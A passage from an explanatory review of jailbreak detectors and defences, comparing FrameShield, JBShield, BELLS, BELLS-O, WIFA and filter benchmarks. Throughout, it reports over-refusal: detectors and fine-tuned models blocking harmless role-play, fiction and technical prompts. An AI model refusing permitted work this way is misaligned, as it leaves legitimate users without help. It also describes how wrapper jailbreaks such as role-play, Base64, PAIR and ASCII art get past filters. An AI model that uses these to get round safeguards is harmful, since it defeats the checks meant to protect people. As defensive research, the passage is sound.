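Farzam and colleagues compared the detectors on GoalFrameBench using eight open models. The last column shows FrameShield-Crit's accuracy on kinds of goal absent from its reference set of harmless prompts.

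| Model | JBShield | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit | FrameShield-Crit, new kinds of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 58% | 80% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 67% | 81% | 73% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 76% | 81% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 79% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 59% | 66% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 94% | 65% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 76% | 89% | 75% |

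FrameShield-Crit beat JBShield on every model, with 74% to 94% accuracy against 59% to 75%. FrameShield-Last beat JBShield on seven models but did much worse on Llama 2. Choosing a layer lowered accuracy on Llama 3 and Mistral. Farzam and colleagues attribute this to training that did not converge properly at some layers.

JBShield's results on GoalFrameBench are far below the 95% in its own paper. The harmless prompts in that paper were instructions such as everyday questions, while many of the harmless prompts in GoalFrameBench are elaborate scenarios. A detector that partly relies on the presence of a scenario will do well on the paper's test and badly on GoalFrameBench.

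The F1 scores suggest that FrameShield's errors vary a lot between models. If half the test prompts were harmful, FrameShield-Last's 58% accuracy and F1 of 0.70 on Llama 2 mean that it caught nearly every jailbreak but also flagged about four in five harmless prompts, far more than the intended 5%. Under the same assumption, FrameShield-Crit's 76% accuracy and F1 of 0.69 on Llama 3 and Mistral mean that it flagged few harmless prompts but missed nearly half of the jailbreaks.

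A second comparison used the original PAIR jailbreaks. FrameShield-Last beat JBShield on accuracy for six of the eight models but on F1 for only one. On Mistral, for example, its accuracy was 92% and its F1 was 0.64, compared with 88% and 0.88 for JBShield. If accuracy has its usual meaning here, FrameShield-Last's two scores are possible together only if jailbreaks made up about 7% to 15% of the test, and a detector that never flagged anything would have been at least 85% accurate. The figures for Llama Guard and the other older detectors match those in the JBShield paper, so they are probably detection rates again. GoalFrameBench is therefore better evidence for FrameShield than this comparison.

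### Does FrameShield depend on the goal?

Farzam and colleagues describe FrameShield as inherently able to handle new goals, because it reads only the framing vector. That depends on how much of the goal is left in that vector. They measured this with *η*², the share of the variation in a vector that a label explains. If *η*² for framing were 100%, all prompts with the same framing would have identical framing vectors. The ranges over the eight models are:

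| | Goal vector | Framing vector |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by the goal | 26–44% | 18–26% |
| Explained by the framing | 14–24% | 22–29% |

The goal vector mostly reflects the goal. The framing vector, the only one FrameShield uses, reflects the framing only slightly more than the goal. On Llama 3, framing explains 22% and the goal explains 18%. On Mistral, the figures are 23% and 19% in the paper's main text but 25% and 26% in its appendix, which shows no separation between framing and goal.

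These percentages may understate the separation. *η*² is well above zero even for random vectors when there are many labels and few prompts for each. The number of plain requests in GoalFrameBench implies 983 goals. If the researchers used the whole collection, chance alone would give about 982/6,268, or 16%, so most of the goal's 18% to 20% on seven of the models could be noise. Some of the framing's share would be noise too, but we can't tell how much without the number of framings.

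In a more direct test, Farzam and colleagues held out whole categories of goal, such as fraud, and built FrameShield's representation of harmless framings from the others. A detector that ignored the goal should have done equally well on familiar and new categories. FrameShield-Last nearly did, averaging 73% accuracy on familiar categories and 72% on new ones. FrameShield-Crit's average fell from 81% to 74%, and its best result, 94% on Qwen2.5, fell the most, to 65%. On three models, FrameShield-Crit did better on the new categories, so the differences may also reflect how hard each category is.

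The way prompts are labeled creates another problem. In the published examples, a prompt counts as harmful when its goal is harmful, and the harmless prompts have much the same kind of framing. The film consultant framing is used in nearly the same words for a harmful goal and for the advice on protecting one's work from piracy. A detector that used only the framing would classify both prompts the same way and get one wrong. To the extent that FrameShield gets both right, it must be using traces of the goal or small differences in how GPT-4.1 wrote the two prompts.

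A detector can score well using only such differences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined an early-layer probe meant to detect harmful requests. Its AUC was 0.64 for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, but 0.87 for separating two collections of harmless prompts, so it was largely recognising the topic or the source. Wang and colleagues' probes had learned how people phrase harmful requests, and their accuracy dropped by 15 to 99 percentage points when the test prompts came from other datasets.

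Testing whether FrameShield detects framings would require putting the same harmful and harmless goals into the same framings and reporting results for all four combinations separately. The test should also include framings written by people. In GoalFrameBench, GPT-4.1 wrote the variations, and another language model wrote the PAIR prompts they imitate, so a detector could learn these models' writing patterns instead of features that reshaping wrappers share.

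Outsiders can't easily run this test because Farzam and colleagues did not release the collection with the preprint. No independent replication seems to have appeared. ICLR lists the work under another title, *Disentangling goal and framing for detecting LLM jailbreaks*, but the abstract describes the same experiments.

FrameShield also needs a model's activations, which companies that rent a chatbot usually can't see. But the prompts in GoalFrameBench are the same for every model, so these companies might be able to run a small open model just to read incoming prompts. Qwen2 has only half a billion parameters, and FrameShield-Crit reached 74% accuracy with it, about the same as with Llama 3.

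### Where the signs of a harmful request weaken

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) comes closer to crossing the two factors. The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into the same four role-play wrappers. On four open models, refusal rates for harmful requests fell from 41–99% without the wrappers to 10% or less with them. The wrappers may not account for all of that drop, because on three of the models the researchers also removed a standing instruction when they added the wrapper.

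They measured how well the model's activations distinguished the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Let *r* be the average difference between the two when the requests are plain, and *δ* the average difference inside a wrapper. The share that survives is

*ρ* = (*δ* · *r*) / ‖*r*‖².

If *r* is (2, 0) and *δ* is (1.6, 0.5), *ρ* is 0.8. In the later layers of three models, when a wrapper had overcome a refusal, *ρ* was 0.75 to 0.80 at the words of the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens just before the answer. The models had represented the request as harmful, but little of that information remained where the answer started. When a model refused despite the wrapper, *ρ* at the tokens just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30.

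A detector that reads only the end of a prompt may therefore miss signs of a jailbreak that appear earlier. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), probes of this kind detected 72% of jailbreaks on Llama, 87% on Mistral and 64% on OLMo 3. Making the probes 16 times wider changed these figures to 78%, 88% and 56%, so a lack of capacity was not the main problem. JBShield also reads the last token. For a slot wrapper, the obvious remedy is to read the activations at the request. A reshaping wrapper spreads the request through the story, so there is no single place to read it. Chowdhury and colleagues did not test wrappers of this kind.

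Their results also suggest that a framing's strength depends on how its parts combine. They split each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and a closing set of task instructions, and tested all eight combinations. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38 percentage points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 54. Adding a persona to both raised it by another 12. The scenario and the instructions each had a smaller effect when the other was missing. A novelist's scene is therefore weaker evidence of a jailbreak without such instructions than with them, much as an encoded string is weaker evidence without an order to obey it.

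The researchers could restore refusals by editing the activations, but the edits also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. Reversing the scenario's effect raised those refusals by 34 percentage points on Llama and 87 on Gemma. The researchers wrote the harmless requests themselves, and nobody independently checked them.

### Falling back on the goal

If a framing detector flags both a novelist and an attacker, a second check has to distinguish their goals. A probe for harmful content could do this using the same activations, but *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) found that such probes often react to the topic. The probes were trained on ordinary datasets of harmful and harmless requests, where their AUC was at least 0.996. They were then tested on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, each pair on the same subject, such as spreading a malicious program and analysing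 one after an attack. Depending on the model, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, so the probes detected some of the difference. But scores varied so much between subjects that no single threshold worked well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using similar pairs, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%. Probes trained on matched pairs could again tell harmful requests from harmless ones on all three models where he tried this. This suggests that the activations contain the necessary information, and that probes trained on easier data could classify that data without using it.

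The pairs were plain requests, without stories or roles, so reshaped requests could be harder to detect. *MMJailBench* (2026) varies the presentation more systematically, putting the same harmful intent in six framings (academic, system, structured, story, code and one based on a safety paradox). However, it measures whether models that accept images comply, not whether a detector recognises the framing.

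A defender who has no access to activations can try to recover the request's goal in words. DoubtProbe, by Yin and colleagues, rebuilds a prompt from an outline and has a language model compare the original with the rebuilt version. It blocks the prompt if the original clearly asks for harmful help, or if the rebuilt version hides or softens a harmful aim. The method doesn't need to separate the wrapper from the payload, so it could in principle handle a request expressed only through a plot. But both conditions depend on a harmful aim, so DoubtProbe would let the widow's loaf through however elaborate the scene became. It would also let through the same scene around any harm that the language model failed to recognise.

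## How many harmless prompts would a wrapper detector stop?

A detector that uses only the wrapper must treat the widow's scene the same way whether she is making bread or something dangerous. How many harmless prompts it would stop depends on how many people write such scenes innocently and how rare jailbreaks are among the prompts a service receives.

### Who uses the same forms innocently

Many people have ordinary reasons to write prompts that resemble wrappers:

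| User | Harmless prompt | What it shares with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist | A scene in which a beekeeper teaches her craft to an apprentice | An expert character who explains a procedure |
| Game player | A tavern keeper who must never step out of character | A role with standing rules |
| Teacher | A pupil who gets fractions wrong, for trainee teachers to correct | A role that suspends the chatbot's usual behaviour |
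| Translator | A letter full of instructions to translate, not to follow | Commands inside pasted text |
| Programmer | A Base64 string from an error log | An encoding |
| Safety researcher | A known jailbreak, with a request to explain how it works | The wrapper itself |

Role-play is the main activity on some services. *State of AI* (2026) analyses traffic through OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many companies. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open models handled there, and programming came second with roughly 15% to 20%. Closed models also handled 42% of all role-play tokens in late 2025. OpenRouter's customers probably use models for role-play more than most people do, and shares of tokens may differ from shares of prompts.

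Character.AI is a service for conversations with invented characters. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined 2,468 user-written descriptions of these characters and related Reddit discussions, and found that the service's two main uses were intimate role-play and exploring stories.

Role-play is a much smaller part of what people do with general-purpose chatbots, but jailbreaks are rare there too. If games and role-play made up 0.4% of a million prompts, that would be 4,000 prompts. Most would look nothing like a jailbreak. A romance with a mafia boss, for example, doesn't require the chatbot to ignore its rules. The harmless prompts most likely to be stopped are those with elaborate instructions about the role, such as an order to stay in character whatever happens.

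### False alarms in a million prompts

Suppose a service receives a million prompts and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks. The other 999,000 are harmless, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. If *π* is the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Jailbreaks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
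|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 0.1% | 997 | 999 | 50% |
| 95.9% | 1% | 959 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 100% | 5% | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2% |

The first row uses the rates that Piet and colleagues report for the Continuous Detector, and the second uses those for Active Monitoring on jailbreaks that produced harmful output. At its rate for all jailbreak attempts, Active Monitoring would flag only 815 of the 1,000.

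Even with the perfect detection assumed in the last row, 98% of alarms are false. FrameShield sets its threshold to target a false positive rate of 5%. Some filters that judge content come close to that rate on real traffic. *PGuard* (2026) describes a filter whose versions intercepted, on average, 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text prompts from real use, fewer than either version of the competing filter Qwen3Guard.

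The result also depends on the assumed 1,000 jailbreaks. About half of a good detector's alarms are correct when its false positive rate equals the share of jailbreaks in the traffic. Piet and colleagues found a share in WildChat equivalent to about 2,700 jailbreaks in a million prompts. At that rate, 73% of the Continuous Detector's alarms would be correct. If only 100 prompts in a million were jailbreaks, 9% of its alarms would be correct.

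The 0.1% rate is an estimate based on about 20 false alarms among 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat. With so few false alarms, chance alone means the rate for similar traffic could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.16%.

### Why everyday prompts give too low a rate

We know less about how the detector treats wrapped benign prompts, which put a harmless request inside a wrapper or framing that jailbreaks also use. Piet and colleagues left out the harmless prompts in JailbreakHub because they came from forums devoted mostly to role-play and world-building. That makes sense for estimating errors in everyday traffic, but it removed many of the prompts most likely to cause false alarms. WildChat probably contains some role-play, but if it is rare enough, a detector could flag much of it and still have a low overall false-positive rate.

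Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts but 30% of the 4,000 role-play prompts in the earlier example. False alarms rise from 999 to about 2,200, and more than half of them affect people who are playing games or writing stories. On a service where half of the harmless prompts are role-play, the detector would raise about 150,000 false alarms per million prompts.

The same people would also be stopped repeatedly. If errors were random, someone who sent 20 ordinary prompts a day would trigger a false alarm about once every seven weeks. A game player who sent the same number, with 30% of them wrongly flagged, would trigger six a day.

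Tests of related detectors suggest that such a gap is realistic. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors, most of them built to detect prompt injection, on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Even at the most favourable threshold, each of the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained themselves flagged 23% to 28% of these prompts. Shire and Kim chose the prompts to provoke errors, so these rates do not estimate how often the detectors would flag harmless prompts in normal use.

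Shire and Kim also tried adding harmless prompts with attack-like features to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts written for the benchmark, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. A developer who tests this fix only on prompts like the new training examples could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

Single words can greatly affect whether a filter flags a harmless prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection. The filter Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. ShieldGemma flagged none, but it also blocked less than 5% of attacks in the tests by Rao and colleagues, so it may flag very little of anything.

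Programmers run into this problem because "ignore" and "override" are ordinary technical terms. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) used 61 harmless texts to test models trained to resist prompt injection. A model trained with the StruQ method refused about 70% of them, including documentation on how to ignore spacing differences between two files. Models trained with SecAlign refused 3% to 7% of general texts containing such words, but 45% to 65% of those that also concerned security. Safety researchers regularly write about attacks, so they would run into the problem especially often.

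### How a wrapper becomes a shortcut

If every role-play prompt in the training data contains a harmful request, a model can reduce its loss by treating role-play as a sign of harm. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset designed to prevent this. The researchers used GPT-4 to identify jailbreak tactics in real conversations and sorted them into about 5,700 groups. Language models then rewrote plain requests, using two to seven tactics for each. Some of the original requests were harmful and others only resembled harmful ones, so the dataset contains 82,728 wrapped harmful prompts and 78,706 wrapped benign prompts. It also contains 50,050 plain prompts of each kind.

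The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on general instructions and different parts of this data. They then tested it on wrapped prompts and on XSTest, a set of plain questions, some of which sound dangerous but are harmless.

| Safety data added to training | Wrapped harmful prompts that succeeded | Wrapped benign prompts refused | Plain harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
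| Harmful only, plain and wrapped | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

With only harmful examples, the model stopped nearly every attack but also refused more than half of the wrapped benign prompts. Refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose by less than two percentage points, so testing on XSTest alone would hardly have revealed this. Using all four kinds of data almost eliminated the extra refusals and raised the attack success rate by only 1.5 points.

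This is strong evidence that a wrapper can become a shortcut, and that wrapped benign examples can prevent this. But the remedy may work less well on prompts that people write themselves. The test contained only 250 wrapped benign prompts, and the same process produced both the training and test prompts. Shire and Kim's remedy also did best on prompts like those it was trained on.

Other tests have since included wrapped harmless prompts. One over-refusal test in *aiXamine* (2025), a system for evaluating models, uses 971 harmless prompts, some plain and others rewritten with jailbreak tactics. An average over both kinds could hide a high refusal rate on the rewritten prompts, so each kind needs its own refusal rate.

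### Training a model to look past the wrapper

In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) put harmful and harmless requests into the same kinds of wrapper and record which prompts contain the same request. Their method, WIFA (Wrapper-Based Intent-Form Augmentation), trains the chatbot rather than a separate detector.

They used 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests and seven families of wrapper:

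- academic research
- fiction
- safety consulting
- a hypothetical case
- a role without rules
- an immoral persona
- restrictions on how the model may phrase its answer.

This produced 1,750 wrapped harmful prompts and 3,500 wrapped benign ones. The researchers also added two unwrapped versions of each harmful request, for a total of 5,750 examples. For every wrapped prompt, the model learns to state the plain request and then respond as it originally did to that request. If the bread question were in the data, the model would learn to restate it and give a recipe, whichever wrapper was used.

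Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples made Qwen2.5, a small open model, refuse far more harmful requests. It also raised the model's refusal rate on difficult harmless requests from 25.7% to 69.7%, so Wu and colleagues developed two other ways to use the data.

WIFA-Boost is designed to prioritize safety. It starts with the same fine-tuning, then continues with the harmful examples and the 500 harmless requests in their unwrapped form. Reversing the two stages removed nearly all of the safety improvement.

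A-GCRT (Anchored Group-Consistent Refusal Training) tries to avoid unnecessary refusals. It looks at the point where the answer starts and compares how strongly the model favours openings such as "Sorry" and "Sure":

*s*(*x*) = strongest score for a refusal opening − strongest score for an answer opening.

A positive *s*(*x*) means that the model leans towards refusing. For each update, A-GCRT takes three wrapped versions of one request and adds this penalty to the usual loss:

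0.3 × (consistency term + anchor term).

The consistency term is the variance of the three scores, so it penalises the model for treating the versions differently. The anchor term pushes their average, *s̄*, towards the correct decision. It is max(0, 5 − *s̄*) for a harmful request and max(0, 5 + *s̄*) for a harmless one.

Suppose the bread question scores −6, −4 and +1 in three wrappers. The model leans towards refusing the third version, although the question is the same. The average is −3, so the consistency term is 8.7 and the anchor term is 2. Training brings the scores closer together and pushes their average below −5. If all three versions scored +1, the model would lean towards refusing every one. The consistency term would then be zero, but the anchor term would rise to 6.

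Wu and colleagues measured safety as the average share of harmful requests that the model refused after five kinds of rewriting. They measured unnecessary refusals with XSTest and 1,319 difficult requests from OR-Bench that sound risky but are harmless.

| Qwen2.5 | Rewritten harmful requests refused | OR-Bench harmless requests refused | XSTest harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.1% | 25.7% | 10.7% |
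| WIFA-Boost | 63.7% | 56.0% | 20.9% |
| A-GCRT | 46.7% | 17.4% | 16.3% |

On Qwen, A-GCRT more than doubled the safety score and reduced refusals on OR-Bench, and no other defence in the comparison did both. However, it increased refusals on XSTest, and on the two other models it increased refusals on OR-Bench, from 30.9% to 38.9% on Llama 3.1 and from 16.1% to 28.5% on Mistral. The Qwen result also depended on the margin in the anchor term, which was set to 5. Halving the margin raised OR-Bench refusals to 29.3%, and doubling it raised them to 61.3%.

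About 70% of A-GCRT's average safety gain on Qwen comes from one kind of rewriting, the Caesar cipher, for which refusals of harmful requests rose from 10.2% to 97.3%. The model may have learned to recognise the harmful requests, or it may now refuse anything in a cipher. Testing it on harmless ciphered requests would distinguish these explanations, but the study did not do this.

The whole evaluation has the same gap, because the harmless requests in OR-Bench and XSTest are difficult but not wrapped. On 15 kinds of attack absent from the training data, the average attack success rate across the three models fell from 47.2% to 9.7% with WIFA-Boost and 12.4% with A-GCRT. A model that refused every prompt in an unfamiliar wrapper would also do well on that test. The training data gives some reason to expect the models to answer the bread question in a familiar wrapper, but Wu and colleagues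 don't report how the models treat harmless requests in unfamiliar ones.

### Responses milder than blocking

A false alarm does less harm if the service responds with something other than an immediate block, such as a second check, logging or human review. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes rephrase after a model refuses, but a prompt that a detector blocks never reaches the model.

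Anthropic's newer classifiers include a second check. A probe that uses little compute reads the model's activations in every conversation and sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous system. In a million prompts, that is 500 refusals instead of 3,800. This system classifies content, but a company could put a wrapper detector in the first stage.

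Suppose the first stage detects 95.9% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, while the second detects 95% and wrongly flags 5%. If their errors are independent, both stages flag 911 of the 1,000 jailbreaks and about 500 harmless prompts, compared with 959 and 9,990 for the first stage alone. Adding the second stage raises the share of correct alarms from 9% to 65%, but the service misses another 48 jailbreaks.

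The improvement depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If the second stage automatically repeated half of the first stage's false alarms and judged the rest independently, about 5,200 false alarms would remain. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two differently worded prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, so they are "one detector with extra latency". A second wrapper detector would probably flag the wrapped bread question again. A request classifier is a better second stage because it can recognize the question as harmless, unless the wrapper misleads it too.

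Logging lets the user get an answer and keeps a record of the alarm. It suits prompts with middling scores, where blocking would nearly always be a mistake. Suppose a company used Piet and colleagues' detector without retraining and lowered its threshold so that the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 1%. In the example of a million prompts, the detector would catch 22 more jailbreaks and flag 8,991 more harmless prompts. A log of these extra prompts could help analysts find a new wrapper.

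Logging does not stop a jailbreak, and it means keeping records of private conversations. Counting alarms by account to find attackers could also flag a novelist who uses the same framing every day.

Human review is more accurate but takes time. At one minute per alarm, the detectors in the first two rows of the arithmetic table would require about 33 and 182 hours of review per million prompts. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would require about 850 hours. A person also can't review a prompt before the user expects an answer, so the service has to answer or refuse in the meantime.

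Piet and colleagues say that Active Monitoring's false positive rate may be too high for retraining a classifier automatically, without the review. In the example above, more than 90% of the prompts Active Monitoring labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless, so a classifier retrained on those labels would learn to block more prompts like them.

Analysts could save time by grouping near-duplicate prompts and reviewing one from each group. If hundreds of players use the same tavern-keeper role-play prompt, an analyst could approve it once for all of them. A request classifier would still check what each player asks.

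## Does judging the wrapper work better than judging the request?

Published tests suggest that judging the request is a better basis for blocking a prompt than judging the wrapper, because detectors that react to wrappers also stop many innocent users. A wrapper detector can still be useful when a request classifier makes the final decision on what each player asks, because it can catch some of what the classifier misses and is usually faster and costs less to run.

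### The argument for judging the request

The harm in a jailbreak comes from the model's answer. A role-play wrapper around a request for a bread recipe is harmless, and answering a dangerous question does the same damage with or without a wrapper. A perfect request classifier would therefore make a wrapper detector unnecessary.

Request classifiers can fail in three ways. An encoding can hide the content, which is why Llama Guard caught only 2.6% of harmful requests in Base64. A new kind of harm may be missing from the classifier's categories. The content can also be ambiguous, since someone hired to test a company's security by breaking into its systems can ask questions that look exactly like a criminal's. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation, but a prompt rarely proves either.

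### Jailbreak detectors that missed plain questions

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared specialised detectors with general models on the BELLS benchmark. It has 990 plain prompts, split equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak prompts. The harmful requests cover 11 categories, including fraud, privacy and malware. The jailbreaks use altered text such as Base64, narrative templates such as role-play, or PAIR, an automated rewriting method.

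The researchers tested five specialised products and six general models. They simply told each general model to output 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was not. The table shows a selection:

| System | Jailbreaks flagged | Plain harmful questions flagged | Plain harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| Mistral Large | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% |
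| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

The paper appears to swap the headings of the first two columns of figures. Lakera Guard averages 66.5% in the separate breakdown of plain questions by type of harm, but the main table lists that figure under "adversarial". The other systems' averages also fit the corrected order.

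LLM Guard flagged four in five jailbreaks and almost no plain harmful questions, so it is close to a pure wrapper detector. It even caught more jailbreaks than Mistral Large did. Its low place in the ranking comes largely from the scoring formula,

score = ¼ × jailbreak detection rate + ¼ × plain detection rate + ½ × (1 − false positive rate).

LLM Guard scores 0.70. A perfect wrapper detector would score only 0.75, because it would not flag plain questions. The lowest score among the general models was 0.825. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that a real filter has to handle every kind of misuse. Their argument is fair for a company choosing a single filter, but less so for a company adding a wrapper detector to other safeguards.

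The specialised detectors also did badly on altered text. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard recognised some elaborate jailbreaks but failed on basic changes such as Base64. Altered text counts for about 19% of the jailbreak detection rate, so a detector that missed all of it could still reach 81%, just above LLM Guard's result. The researchers conclude that these products match familiar patterns without understanding the request. They may be right, but Base64 is also one of the easiest wrappers to recognise by its form, as the characters-per-token test showed, and these products evidently lacked such a check.

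The "bitter lesson" of the title is the observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. Mariaccia and colleagues extend it to misuse detection, arguing that a detector needs a general model's broad abilities to recognise varied misuse. They also found that models often answer questions that they classify as harmful when asked to judge them separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this about 30% of the time and Mistral Large more than half the time. A company could therefore improve its safeguards just by first asking the same model whether the prompt is harmful.

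GPT-4 may have had an advantage, since it helped label the prompts. More importantly, the false positive rate counts only plain harmless questions. The researchers left wrapped harmless prompts out of the score because they considered the right response ambiguous.

### Harmless requests inside the same wrappers

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to BELLS, labels a wrapped prompt harmless if the request inside it is harmless. It evaluated 33 detectors from 17 developers. The jailbreak test has 19,049 prompts from four collections, and 1,945 of them carry harmless requests. One collection, built for the study, applies the same 13 techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, so comparing the two groups shows whether a detector reacts to the wrapper or the request.

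| Detector | Wrapped harmful prompts flagged | Wrapped harmless prompts flagged | Delay per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |
| LLM Guard | 63.4% | 50.4% | 0.02 s | $0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | $1.05 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s | $0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 2.03 s | $1.25 |

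A detector that looked only at the wrapper would flag the same share of both groups. The shares differ by 13 to 14 percentage points for the three specialised detectors in the table and by 75 points for GPT-5.2. These gaps are approximate because one of the four collections has no harmless prompts. LLM Guard flagged none of the plain harmless questions in BELLS but half of the wrapped harmless ones here. A wrapper detector would be expected to behave this way, and this would be a serious problem for novelists and game players.

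General models also flag wrapped harmless prompts, with a median false positive rate of 14.2%, or about one in seven. Newer or larger models improved mostly by flagging fewer harmless prompts, not by catching more jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, caught about as many jailbreaks as Sonnet 4.5 but cut the false positive rate from 25.6% to 14.4%.

Neither approach worked well on ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form pictures of letters. Seventeen of the 19 systems in the jailbreak test caught fewer than half of these prompts, and the specialised detectors that caught them also flagged most of the harmless ones.

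BELLS-O also complicates the bitter lesson, because small classifiers specialised in harmful content did as well as general models on plain requests. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests in 0.19 seconds and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% in 0.72 seconds.

Waibl and colleagues ran most specialised systems only on the task they were built for, so they didn't test Qwen3Guard on the wrapped prompts. On those prompts, they compared small detectors trained on attacks with large models asked about harm, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from size.

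Specialised detectors clearly outperformed general models on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. An instruction planted in someone else's document can be an attack even if following it would be harmless, so the form of the prompt matters more here. The general models were also at a disadvantage because their instructions covered harm but did not mention injection.

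### Filtering the answer as well

A filter that misses a harmful request can still catch the model's answer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, where a jailbreak succeeds only if the filter misses both the prompt and the answer. They collected 417 distinct harmful requests and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They applied nine automated attacks to the harmful requests and tested six filters. At least one filter could detect nearly every attack.

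The filters differed most on hidden content. The table compares PAIR, which rewrites the request fluently, with CodeChameleon, which disguises it as a programming task. Each range covers the five open models that the attacks targeted.

| Filter | PAIR prompts flagged | CodeChameleon prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 57–73% | 2–5% |
| Llama Guard | 67–87% | 35–56% |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 73–98% | 97–99% |
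| Prompt Guard | 99–100% | 100% for four models, 0% for one |

OpenAI's moderation filter and o3 both judge content, but the filter missed nearly all the disguised requests while o3 caught nearly all of them. A large classifier may therefore catch disguised requests that a small one misses. Checking the answers also helped the small classifiers. When Llama Guard checked both requests and answers, the share of CodeChameleon attacks it stopped rose to between 55% and 80%.

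Prompt Guard looks almost perfect here, but it also flagged 12% to 55% of models' answers to PAIR prompts. Those answers contain no wrapper, so it was probably flagging a lot of ordinary text. The "at least one filter" result doesn't describe a defence that a company could simply install, because running all six filters would also combine their false alarms, and choosing the right one for each attack requires knowing the attack in advance. The harmless requests in this study match the harmful ones by topic, so they test a different weakness from the wrapped bread question.

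### Telling a model to ignore the framing

Prompt Guard did far worse on attacks against government chatbots in Singapore. For *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) collected 770 harmless prompts from real users of these chatbots and generated 159 attacks with PAIR. The harmless prompts include ordinary work instructions that look like attacks because they are phrased as forceful commands.

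Le and colleagues, who work for the government technology agency GovTech, used general models as judges. Their instructions tell the judge to disregard any fictional, academic or programming frame, identify the core request and put it in a category. The judge then has to criticise its own draft verdict before giving a final one. The paper's precision and recall figures imply these counts:

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 159) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 770) | Delay |
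|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 125 | 3 | 4.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 146 | 37 | 2.0 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 138 | 30 | 1.5 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 117 | 15 | 0.5 s |
| Qwen3Guard (smallest version) | 86 | 74 | 1.0 s |
| Prompt Guard | 25 | 37 | 0.04 s |

Prompt Guard and Gemini 3 Flash flagged the same number of harmless prompts, but Gemini caught almost six times as many attacks. In Xin and colleagues' test, which also used PAIR, Prompt Guard caught at least 99%. Different versions, thresholds or targets could explain the gap, but it is still a reason not to choose a detector based on one test. Another row in the Singapore results implies that Amazon's detector flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts and only 59 attacks, which looks like a set-up error.

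Qwen3Guard's result partly fills the gap in BELLS-O. A small request classifier that does very well on plain requests can do badly on rewritten ones. However, Le and colleagues used a smaller version of Qwen3Guard than the one that led the BELLS-O ranking.

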